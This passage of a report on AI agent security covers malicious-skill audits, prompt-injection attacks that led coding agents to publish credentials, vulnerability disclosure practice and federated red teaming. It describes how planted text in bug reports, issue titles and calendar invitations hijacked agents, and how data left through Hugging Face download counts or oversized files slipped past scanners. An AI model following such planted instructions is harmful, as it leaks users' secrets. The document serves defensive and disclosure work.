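Beurer-Kellner and colleagues automatically scanned 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February and manually confirmed that 76 were malicious. They did not have time to check every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum. Their scanner flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of skills, or about 434, which could include all 341 that Koi found. The two companies' findings may therefore agree much more than their totals suggest.

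| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857, the whole marketplace | Malicious skills, validated by a researcher | 341 (12%) |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | 824 (about 8%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
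| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Skills with any security issue that the scanner flagged | 1,467 (37%) |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | Skills that ClawHub's automated review called malicious | 206 (0.3%) |

A few attackers can also inflate the count of malicious skills by publishing many copies. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites the security team Antiy CERT, which counted 1,184 malicious skills from only twelve accounts. One account had published 677 of them, so banning it early would have prevented 57% of the total. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 malicious ClawHub skills used the same trick, presenting a fake program as something to install first. The number of malicious skills helps to estimate a user's chance of encountering one, but a marketplace planning its defences would learn more from the number of attackers and methods.

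Later papers sometimes misstate the share of ClawHub skills that were malicious because they use the wrong total. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the marketplace. When Koi counted 824, ClawHub had over 10,700 skills, so the share was about 8%.

### Malicious skills and vulnerable skills

A malicious skill is one whose author means to do harm, such as a skill that secretly sends the spreadsheet to its author. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone else could exploit, though its author may be honest. For example, a skill that summarises strangers' emails is vulnerable to the spreadsheet attack even if it works as advertised.

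The remedies also differ. ClawHub can delete a malicious skill, and its *Safety and Operations* tells users to report such skills to the marketplace. It tells them to report vulnerable code to the skill's publisher, because ClawHub does not repair other people's skills. If the publisher has lost interest, the flaw may remain indefinitely.

The security company ClawSecure reported vulnerabilities in 41.7% of skills. This figure can't be added to Koi's 12% for malicious skills to get the total share of dangerous skills, because the samples differ and many malicious skills are also vulnerable, so they would be counted twice. Snyk's scanner found careless handling of passwords or keys in 63% of the skills its researchers had confirmed as malicious.

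The share of skills counted as vulnerable depends heavily on what the scanner treats as a problem. Snyk's scanner, for example, flags any skill with direct access to money, although a skill for managing a bank account could hardly work without it. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show that honest mistakes are more than three times as serious as attacks.

Snyk confused the two categories in its own publicity. Its researchers found 1,467 skills with at least one issue of any severity, including 534 with a critical one. But the headline of its announcement (Snyk, 2026) refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads" and to prompt injection in 36% of skills. In the technical report, about 37% of skills had an issue of any kind, and the scanner detected prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. The headline figure is therefore about 19 times the number of malicious skills the researchers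 had confirmed.

Other websites copied the mistake. VentureIO's *Are Claude skills safe in 2026?* lists 1,467 "distinct malicious payloads" among the findings. Readers could have found the error in the technical report, but those who trusted the company's headline had little reason to check.

Snyk also said in its announcement that if someone had installed a skill in the past month, there was a 13% chance it had a critical flaw. This would be true only if people chose skills at random. The researchers found no critical issues in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, another directory, so people who install popular skills there probably face a much lower risk.

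### What unpaid auditors do well and badly

Open access made the first audits fast. Koi examined the whole marketplace within days, and Snyk published its study on 5 February. Koi released the names of all 341 skills, the addresses of the attackers' servers and an explanation of how the malware worked. Other people could check these claims and block the attackers without waiting for ClawHub.

The audits overlapped considerably. Snyk listed eight confirmed malicious skills that were still available on 5 February, and several of them, including base-agent and bybit-agent, share names with skills on the list Koi had already given to ClawHub. Two independent audits are more convincing than one, but removing the skills mattered more than finding them again. Snyk's researchers complained that there was still no practical way to feed security findings back into the marketplace. Shared record formats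 might have helped, although ClawHub would still have needed staff to act on the records.

Security companies do this work for free partly because it advertises their products. Koi recommends its own scanner in its report, and Snyk's researchers recommend Snyk's. This gives companies a reason to choose broad definitions and alarming headlines, and to judge their own tools generously. Their findings can still be true, and the skills Koi names are good evidence because others can inspect them.

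Snyk's researchers report that their scanner's critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills. But they had found those skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so the sample probably included few that it had missed. In *MalSkillBench*, which covers a wider range of attacks than the campaigns of early 2026, a Snyk scanner caught only 28.7% of malicious skills, although 93.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious.

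Maintainers have their own interests to defend. Steinberger complains about *Agents of Chaos*, a paper (unrelated to CrowdStrike's game) in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He argues that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. His objection to the disabled guardrails is fair, but OpenClaw's own policy leaves the sandbox off by default. An audit should list every setting that differs from the default, so that readers can tell which failures ordinary users would face.

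Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that 78% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June had neither a star nor a comment. About 85% of the skills they could read mentioned at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or using the network. Stars and comments are a poor measure of review because someone could read a skill carefully and leave neither, but there is no sign that users are checking most of the marketplace.

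Outside auditing has also become harder in some ways. A public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline between March and June, and the site stopped showing comments. Koc and colleagues partly made up for this by releasing a cleaned dataset of 67,453 skills with the scanners' results.

### What later scans found

The new checks did not stop every attack. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two delivered malware with the same fake-installation trick that Koi had described in February. Another hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

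The other two contained financial schemes that antivirus software is poorly suited to detect. One was presented as an adviser on banks and brokers but contained instructions for the agent to recommend links that earned its author a commission. The second had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to promote a token that its operator had already bought cheaply.

In June, Manifold Security also found that 23 of 1,508 skills had names falsely suggesting that they came from OpenClaw or ClawHub, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. There was no evidence that the skills contained malicious code. ClawHub removed them within two days, much faster than it responded to the padded file.

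The share of malicious skills on ClawHub fell from the 12% Koi found in early February to 0.3% in the review of 31 May, but this is weak evidence that the checks worked. ClawHub had grown more than twentyfold, so the share would have fallen to 0.5% even if all 341 original malicious skills had stayed and every new skill had been harmless. The later figure also depends on automated verdicts, nearly all from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and includes a browsing skill that ClawHub rejected for promoting ways around websites' bot detection.

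The same review classed another 25,504 skills as "suspicious", meaning someone should check them before trusting them. One was a genuine remote control for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that did not properly disclose other ways of sending it commands. Automated labels also create work for honest authors. In the month before the end of April, ClawHub handled around 460 appeals over skills that its scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

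The scanners rarely agree. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of three scanners flagged, all three flagged only 468. Koc and colleagues argue that the tools specialise, because VirusTotal flagged 73% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's SkillSpector only 7%. The tools do inspect different things, but the malicious skills are poor evidence of how well SkillSpector works, because it returned no result for 192 of the 206 and flagged all 14 of the others.

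Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, compared with 25% for VirusTotal and 22% for a scanner that searches for dangerous code patterns. The reviewers also thought that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed a closer look. They were judging whether a skill deserved human review, not whether it was malicious. The sample was also drawn from only 276 skills whose files matched an archived copy exactly. The results are a good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof of safety, but they do not mean that a quarter of ClawHub's apparently clean skills are dangerous.

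Reading all 65,175 of June's skills by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take about 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Reading the most popular 1% would take about four weeks and cover 21% of all downloads. Attackers can inflate their skills' download counts, but that would only get those skills reviewed sooner.

Reviewers would also have to check updates. Attackers have cloned AI skills and only later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. A marketplace could keep serving the last version a person reviewed until someone has checked the new one, although this would delay urgent security fixes.

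## What users and other vendors are told after a flaw is found

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that had worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies had already paid for reports of the attack, but none had issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE, so customers had no formal notice that their credentials might be at risk.

### One attack on three coding agents

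The agents run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs automatically when something happens in a code project, such as a stranger filing a bug report or proposing a change. The agent reads the stranger's text as part of its task. The job also holds credentials, such as the key for the project's paid access to a model. Guan (2026) showed in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that instructions planted in the text could make each agent publish those credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. The attacks exposed keys for Anthropic's and Google's models, as well as several GitHub tokens, and could also have exposed any other secret that a project made available to the job.

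By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change, so the attack on Anthropic's tool mainly threatened projects that had overridden this setting. The attack on GitHub's Copilot Agent required someone to assign the bug report to the agent, although that person could not see the malicious part of the report.

Guan first reported the flaw in October 2025, in Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed code changes for security problems. Anthropic asked whether the attack could steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tried the same idea on the other two agents. GitHub at first closed their report as a known issue that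 it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan used Copilot's own code to show that GitHub had designed the product to prevent such thefts, and it paid in March 2026.

| Product | Payment | Vendor's response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Broader access to tools than a security review needs |
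| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | The same tools as before |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | Called the problem a known limitation of its design | GitHub was still looking for ways to restrict access |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan's own report and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* both give it as $1,337. The SecurityWeek article also includes Guan's account of the weaknesses that remained. Anthropic paid $100, which is strangely small for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10. It probably classed the report as one that led to a change in documentation, since its current policy offers $100 for those.

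It is a little unfair to say Anthropic "kept quiet", because its documentation now warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. New users may well read that warning, but someone who installed the tool a month before Guan's report has no reason to look at the documentation again, and a company's security scanner will not find the warning there.

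### When a silent repair is enough

Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's servers, so GitHub can replace the faulty code for every customer at once. The other two tools are software that a project adds to its own jobs, and many projects pin them to one exact version, which stays in use until someone changes the setting. Guan told Lyons that some users were definitely pinned to a vulnerable version. If the vendor repairs the tool without telling anyone, these users will keep running the flawed version.

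Customers often pin their software to a fixed version so that a malicious update can't arrive unnoticed. This can fail. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in four vendors' coding agents that let a plugin's owner replace a pinned version with malicious code. Customers who pin are often the careful ones, but when a vendor repairs a flaw without announcing it, they are worse protected than customers who accept every update, because they don't know they need the new version.

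Fixing a flaw in public code without announcing it may also alert attackers but not most customers, who do not read change histories. Anthropic's block on one command is in the tool's public change history, where an attacker who follows the project could notice it and work out why it was added.

Fixing a flaw, even in a hosted service, only prevents future thefts. A key stolen last week still works until someone cancels it, and its owner may not notice the theft, because an attacker could copy the key from the agent's message and then delete the message. A vendor can therefore reasonably stay silent if it can confirm from its logs that nobody used the flaw, or if it can cancel every exposed credential itself. GitHub could cancel its own tokens, but only the customer or Anthropic could cancel a customer's Anthropic key.

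### Which AI flaws get a CVE

OpenAI (2025) is authorised to assign CVEs to flaws in its own products and has published its rules for doing so. It generally assigns them to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve, but not to problems on its servers. It also excludes misconfigurations, "defense-in-depth" fixes (extra layers of protection) and model-safety problems such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses.

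Under these rules, if a hidden instruction makes ChatGPT send out a salary spreadsheet from OpenAI's servers, the flaw will probably get no CVE, even if many customers lose files. If the same instruction gets the coding agent Codex past an approval step on an employee's laptop, the flaw probably should get one. OpenAI does not list prompt injection among the exclusions, but it could call the flaw a policy bypass or describe the repair as defence in depth. The wording therefore gives OpenAI a lot of discretion over flaws in its own product.

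Not giving server-side flaws a CVE number makes some sense, because customers have no old copies of the software to replace. But they may still need to cancel keys or check what an agent sent, and an ordinary advisory could tell them the dates of the exposure and which data was at risk.

The policy also covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. A customer running an old version of Codex faces the same danger whoever found the flaw. This limit will matter more as OpenAI's own models find more of its vulnerabilities, unless OpenAI publishes those findings another way.

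A CVE record can cover an attack that relies on prompt injection without implying that a later version is safe from injection, which a vendor might object would mislead people. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) does this by treating the injection as a precondition and an overly broad permission as the flaw. Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user. An attacker who had already got malicious text in front of the agent could use those visits to smuggle data out. The record lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163, and no known exploitation. The advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces, says that users who update automatically already have the fix and that everyone else needs to update.

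This flaw scored only 6.0, while the one Guan found in another Anthropic product scored 9.4 and had no CVE when Guan published. A CVE record for Guan's flaw could have listed the unrestricted tool access and the version in which Anthropic reduced it, with a warning that the fix was partial. The difficulty of fixing prompt injection therefore seems a weak reason not to assign a CVE.

### Waiting for written confirmation

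In its bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone else that a flaw exists until they have "received written confirmation from us". It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation, though it also refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. A researcher who publishes without confirmation might lose Anthropic's promise not to sue, which covers only people who follow the policy. OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent until it has "a solution or sufficient mitigation", and then agrees a date with them. This condition is more specific than Anthropic's, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

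Delaying publication of a flaw can work well when the vendor responds. In January 2026 the researcher RyotaK reported a flaw in Claude Code GitHub Action, which lets projects run Claude automatically, and Anthropic repaired the central problem within four days. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker could have taken over vulnerable projects by opening a single issue. The attacker could also have put malicious code into Anthropic's own tool, which other projects download. Anthropic added more protections through the spring, and the details became public in June. The delay gave Anthropic time to test those protections, but a user who stayed on an old version might not have heard about the flaw for about five months, even though Anthropic had largely repaired it in the first week.

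Competitors can also publish such findings. In June, Microsoft (2026) described how the same Anthropic tool could expose secrets when it read untrusted material. Microsoft owns GitHub, which had issued no advisory about Copilot Agent when Guan went public in April. Companies have a reason to be more open about a rival's flaws than about their own, and customers can benefit from that openness.

The best evidence of what happens when a vendor never replies comes from Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installations. In December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that a stranger could hijack this agent through the title of a bug report, then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email, tried to reach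 Cline three more times, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable bug-sorting job the same day and later called its slow response "unacceptable".

Cline cancelled the wrong token after the disclosure, so users were still at risk. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The thief probably had the token before Khan's post, so early publication was probably not to blame. Khan had found signs of tampering dating from 31 January to 3 February, and the day after the post an anonymous person claimed to have working credentials. If Khan had kept waiting for permission to publish, the vulnerable job might have run for much longer.

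Under fixed-deadline disclosure, the finder sets a publication date at the start and keeps to it whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. The safe-harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues, for example, would usually keep details confidential for 90 days. A deadline stops the vendor from extending secrecy by not answering. But 90 days from Khan's first report would have ended on 1 April, two months after the first signs of tampering. A single deadline also doesn't suit complicated repairs. GitHub might need far longer to redesign how an agent stores credentials than to correct one line of code.

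A better rule would depend on how the vendor behaves. Ninety days seems fair for a vendor that replies and reports progress, with an extension if both sides agree. If the vendor does not acknowledge a serious report within two or three weeks, the finder should be free to warn users, or sooner if someone is already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic could adopt most of this by asking researchers to wait for its confirmation or for 90 days, whichever comes first.

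### Publishing without a complete fix

A deadline decides when a finder may publish. It does not decide how much to reveal about an attack that may still work afterwards.

People who favour early publication argue that customers can often protect themselves without the vendor's help. A customer can stop the agent from running commands, require approval before a job reads an outsider's text, or replace its keys. Opponents argue that criminals also learn the attack from what is published, and that many customers will never read the warning.

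Some invented numbers show what this dispute depends on. Suppose 1,000 projects use a vulnerable agent, and without publication attackers would rob 5% of them over three months, or 50 projects. After publication, 70% of the projects switch off the risky tool, but attackers rob 15% of the remaining 300, or 45 projects. Publication then does slightly more good than harm. In general it reduces the number of thefts if

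*(1 − a) × q₁ < q₀*

where *a* is the share of customers who protect themselves, *q₀* is the rate of theft without publication, and *q₁* is the rate among unprotected customers after it. If 70% act, the rate among the others can more than triple before publication does net harm. If customers can do nothing, *a* is zero, and early publication helps only by making the vendor hurry. That was much of its value in Cline's case.

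Delayed publication gives engineers time to test and distribute a fix before others copy the attack. But prompt injection often has no complete fix, so a promise to wait for one could keep the flaw secret forever. Attackers can also find the flaw themselves. Before Khan published, a security company had already described the kind of mistake Cline had made, and Khan's tool for automating part of the attack was already public.

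With partial publication, the finder names the product, the affected versions, the data at risk and the precautions, but withholds the working attack. Outsiders then cannot check whether the flaw is as serious as the finder says, though an independent reviewer could if given the full report. A capable attacker may also reconstruct the attack, especially if the missing part is only a few sentences of persuasive text. This makes withholding it less useful, but it still helps because some criminals will not bother to reconstruct it.

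Partial publication seems the best choice when customers can do something useful with the information. The vendor could issue a notice on the day it releases its first protection, and the finder could add the technical details at the deadline. In Guan's case, users would have been warned in November 2025 that the tool was unsafe to use on changes submitted by strangers, about five months before the full account. The warning might also have led attackers to try similar tools from Google and GitHub, so the vendors would have needed to coordinate the timing.

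### Three patches to Claude Code

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the company Novee presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. He attacked the agents in the vendors' own code projects, using the default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame careless customers.

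Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's agent, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. Claude Code put commands through 23 checks, but one option that the checks treated as harmless text could make it run another program. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line, and Meged got secrets out through read operations that needed no approval. Finally, Meged had the agent fetch files from Hugging Face and used the site's public download counts to carry the data. This flaw is CVE-2026-54316, the only identifier that *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) lists for the three vendors' flaws.

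The first two patches did not remove the underlying weakness. Each blocked one route of attack, but the agent still read strangers' text in a job where it could access secrets and send data out. Guan made the same criticism of Anthropic's response in the earlier case, where blocking one command left others that could do the same thing. The third patch may have held, and Anthropic has since added new security features, but the two incomplete fixes are a good reason not to assume that a patched version can safely read strangers' text.

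Google and OpenAI changed more of the design. Gemini CLI withheld secrets from the commands it ran, but those commands could read the secrets from the program that had started them. Guan had found nearly the same gap in Copilot Agent. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed what the agent trusts when it runs unattended, although this could break customers' existing set-ups.

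Codex worked in two stages that shared a folder. An attacker could get the first stage to leave instructions in a file, and the second stage, which had more permissions, would trust them. OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs, which removes the path between them and so should also stop attacks that use different wording. A fair comparison with Anthropic would still require someone to attack the new designs as persistently as Meged attacked Claude Code.

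OpenAI changed its own project, and the researchers warned that other organisations with similar two-stage jobs might still be vulnerable. Those organisations cannot fix the problem by installing a new version. They need a description of the dangerous arrangement, which OpenAI has partly supplied by documenting the file as untrusted input. A CVE would fit this case poorly, and under OpenAI's policy the flaw would probably count as a misconfiguration.

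### What the law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer that learns of such a problem has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

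Manufacturers file these reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the reports go to national response teams (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The authorities do not automatically publish the reports. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users. This requirement matters most to a customer with a pinned agent.

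The law covers apps and computer programs as well as devices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). It therefore probably covers coding agents that vendors sell in the EU for installation on customers' machines. The servers behind an installed agent may be covered too, but coverage is less certain for an assistant that people use only through a browser. The position of open-source projects is also uncertain. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty also applies to "stewards", organisations that support open-source software, to the extent that they take part in its development. However, ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page mentions stewards only with the words "once applicable", so their duty does not seem to have begun.

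The duty still applies after a manufacturer ends support for a product. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the 24-hour reporting period, but that manufacturers need not search their old products for exploited flaws. If someone released a malicious version of an agent today, as happened to Cline in February, its manufacturer would probably have to report it within a day of finding out. It is less clear what a manufacturer would have to do about a warning sent to an inbox that nobody reads, as Khan's emails were, because the period starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware.

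The duty would probably not have applied to Guan's findings even if the law had been in force, since the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations. It probably would not have applied to CVE-2026-54316 either. Under this duty, the vendor and the researcher decide whether to warn customers about flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

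## Federated red teaming: sharing tests and findings between organisations

People who find a flaw in an agent platform often report it to only one vendor, even if rival products have the same weakness. Federated red teaming is one way to get such findings to everyone who needs them. The term has no settled meaning, but in a workable version, independent organisations, such as a university, a government institute and a security firm, would test platforms under their own agreements with vendors. They would follow common rules on what they may attack and how they treat data, and record their findings in a common format. A coordinator would pass each finding to the companies that can fix it. All the members would agree in advance who may see which findings, since few vendors would join if their rivals could freely browse working attacks on their products.

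A federation would test real products throughout the year, whereas a joint competition exposes several vendors' models to the same attacks for only a few weeks and with simulated tools. A bounty platform such as HackerOne hosts programmes for many vendors, but a report to one vendor normally stays with that vendor. A single central auditor would be easier to organise than a federation, but nobody else would be in a position to notice what it missed.

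### A flaw in a shared calendar connector

Suppose three companies' AI assistants, Alder, Birch and Cedar, use the same calendar connector, which a small fourth company maintains. When a stranger sends an invitation, the connector passes the invitation's description to the model as if the user had typed it. A university researcher with permission to test Alder hides an instruction in an invitation. In 12 of 40 tries, Alder follows the instruction and emails the test user's meeting notes to an outside address. The table traces this invented case through to publication.

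| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discovery: the researcher sends the coordinator a record of the attack | The researcher decides what to report |
| 1–5 | Confirmation: testers who already have access to Birch and Cedar repeat the attack, which works in 6 of 40 tries on Birch and none of 40 on Cedar | The coordinator decides whether the flaw is real and who has it |
| 6 | Notice: the connector's developer and all three vendors receive the attack | The coordinator, under rules the members have already accepted |
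| 6 | Embargo: everyone agrees to publish nothing until day 51 | The coordinator sets the date after hearing from the researcher and the companies |
| 20–35 | Repair: the developer corrects the connector; Alder and Cedar install the new version, while Birch only adds a filter | Each company chooses its own repair |
| 36–42 | Retesting: the attack fails on Alder and Cedar but works in 2 of 40 tries on Birch, which then installs the new version | The testers judge whether the attack still works; the vendor decides whether to do more |
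| 51 | Publication: customers learn which versions are safe; the exact invitation follows a month later | The coordinator writes the notice and the researcher writes the technical account |

The coordinator notifies Cedar even though the attack never worked there. An attack that succeeds 7% of the time would still fail all 40 attempts in about one in twenty such tests. Cedar also receives the stranger's text with the same false label, so a better-worded invitation might succeed.

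The final retest of Birch needs similar care, so the testers also check directly that the connector now labels the text as a stranger's.

The embargo restricts only publication, so Alder can fix the flaw and protect its customers without waiting for Birch. The coordinator cannot force anyone to fix anything. If Birch did nothing, the coordinator would still publish on day 51 and advise Birch's customers to disconnect their calendars. It would publish sooner if criminals started using the attack.

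### The parts that already exist

The Next Web reported, in its coverage of the theft of credentials through coding agents on GitHub, that there was no established framework for disclosing flaws in agents. Parts of one do exist, and the closest to a coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University, where it is based, added a response team for AI security in November 2023.

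The CERT Coordination Center has already coordinated the disclosure of a finding that affected much of the AI industry. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on up to eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The centre notified most of the vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. Most vendors had 50 days to respond, but X had 17.

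According to the CERT/CC note, various vendors provided statements and changed their services, but the only statement it records is from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. It lists the other six vendors' status as "Unknown". CERT/CC could evidently reach the whole industry, but a customer could not use its record to find out which products were safe.

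A researcher also has to know that such a coordinator exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many AI researchers did not know about the available channels. Someone whose finding affected several developers usually had to fill in a separate form for each.

FLARE-AI presents a web form of the same name for reporting AI flaws, developed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. The form has six required questions and up to 30 in all. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could use it. The form then produces a report that software can read, which the user can download or send to several developers, agencies and databases at once. It does not accept reports involving child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, but shows users where to report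 them instead.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that users can send these reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. CERT/CC staff review them, arrange disclosure with affected vendors and can assign CVEs. So a researcher could already take the calendar flaw through much of the process in the example. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or helps recipients handle reports faster.

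Public databases of AI flaws, such as the AI Incident Database and AVID, also accept reports about any company's system. They are useful for studying past failures, but adding an entry does not involve agreeing an embargo or retesting a repair. The databases for ordinary software flaws may change. The US standards agency NIST asked in August 2026 how to modernise its National Vulnerability Database, and Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to the CVE system in their reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*.

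The US government has started a more ambitious project called Gold Eagle. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators, to coordinate the discovery, checking and repair of software vulnerabilities. Open-source providers are also taking part, according to The Record.

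Gold Eagle opened in July, but it cannot order companies to fix flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the government had not said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but said the project could help organisations decide what to patch first. It may help less with prompt injection, which often involves no faulty line of code to patch.

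AI companies have done more to agree on terms and procedures than to exchange findings. The Frontier Model Forum has published common terms for attacks on agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) offers a common response plan with defined roles. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes rehearsals in which the US cybersecurity agency tested a draft plan for working with AI companies. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws that the competitors' models might also have.

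### Common tests and certificates

Other parts of a federation are still proposals. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls for disclosure centres that tag reports and send them to organisations that subscribe to those tags. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity. In the calendar case, vendors that subscribed to the connector's name would get the report without the coordinator having to identify them. The coordinator should still check for other users of the connector, because a vendor might forget to subscribe.

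Majumdar and colleagues also want standard report templates, rules of engagement for testers and safe harbours. They acknowledge that methods from conventional security may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies by chance. According to Longpre and colleagues, ISO and ETSI are developing standards for reporting AI flaws.

Shared software could make tests more consistent before a formal standard arrives. The software company Red Hat has launched an open-source project called asago with partners including Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM Research and the Alan Turing Institute. Its developers want it to turn an organisation's written AI policy into test scenarios, run them with existing red-teaming tools and recommend fixes. The project is at an early stage, and its members are sharing tools, not findings. But testers at two organisations could compare their results much more easily if they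 ran the same scenarios.

Certificates based on common tests would be simple for customers to use but easy to misread, because red teaming cannot prove that a product has no flaws. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a practitioner compares red teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, where a positive result is more reliable than a negative one.

Certifying how a vendor handles reports would be better. A certificate could confirm that the vendor accepts reports from the federation, lets outsiders retest its fixes and warns customers when they need to act. An auditor could check this against dated records. The certificate would help a customer choose between two vendors that are both likely to have flaws, though it would not guarantee that the next attack will fail.

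### Whether the public gets a say

A federation could also include members of the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes that public bodies and companies that build AI applications invite ordinary people to test the applications together. The proposal is based on three exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024. Several contributors to the paper work for Humane Intelligence or for Singapore's regulator, which was a partner in one of the exercises.

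| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot with NIST | 457 people enrolled; any adult US resident could join | Three language models, in tasks about meals, travel and television | Scenarios from NIST's testing programme |
| CAMLIS security conference | Two teams chosen from the pilot's 30 highest scorers | Office software and models from four owners | Six categories from an existing list of AI risks |
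| Singapore challenge | People across nine countries | Bias in different languages and cultures | A method that the partner institutes developed |

Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises help civil society keep its "agenda-setting power" over AI. The exercises only weakly support this claim. In the US pilot, participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice and a television guide reveal spoilers, but NIST had chosen those tasks. The testers at CAMLIS had somewhat more influence, because the organisers also asked them whether the risk categories were useful. Singapore's government is using its results to develop new tests, but the paper does not identify any product that a company changed because of the exercises.

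Singh and colleagues are more sceptical. They conducted 26 interviews and attended three public events: a large exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, an expert-led test of election misinformation in January 2024, and a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, the following month. They describe a "power asymmetry" in which the public could test finished systems but had no direct influence on those still in development.

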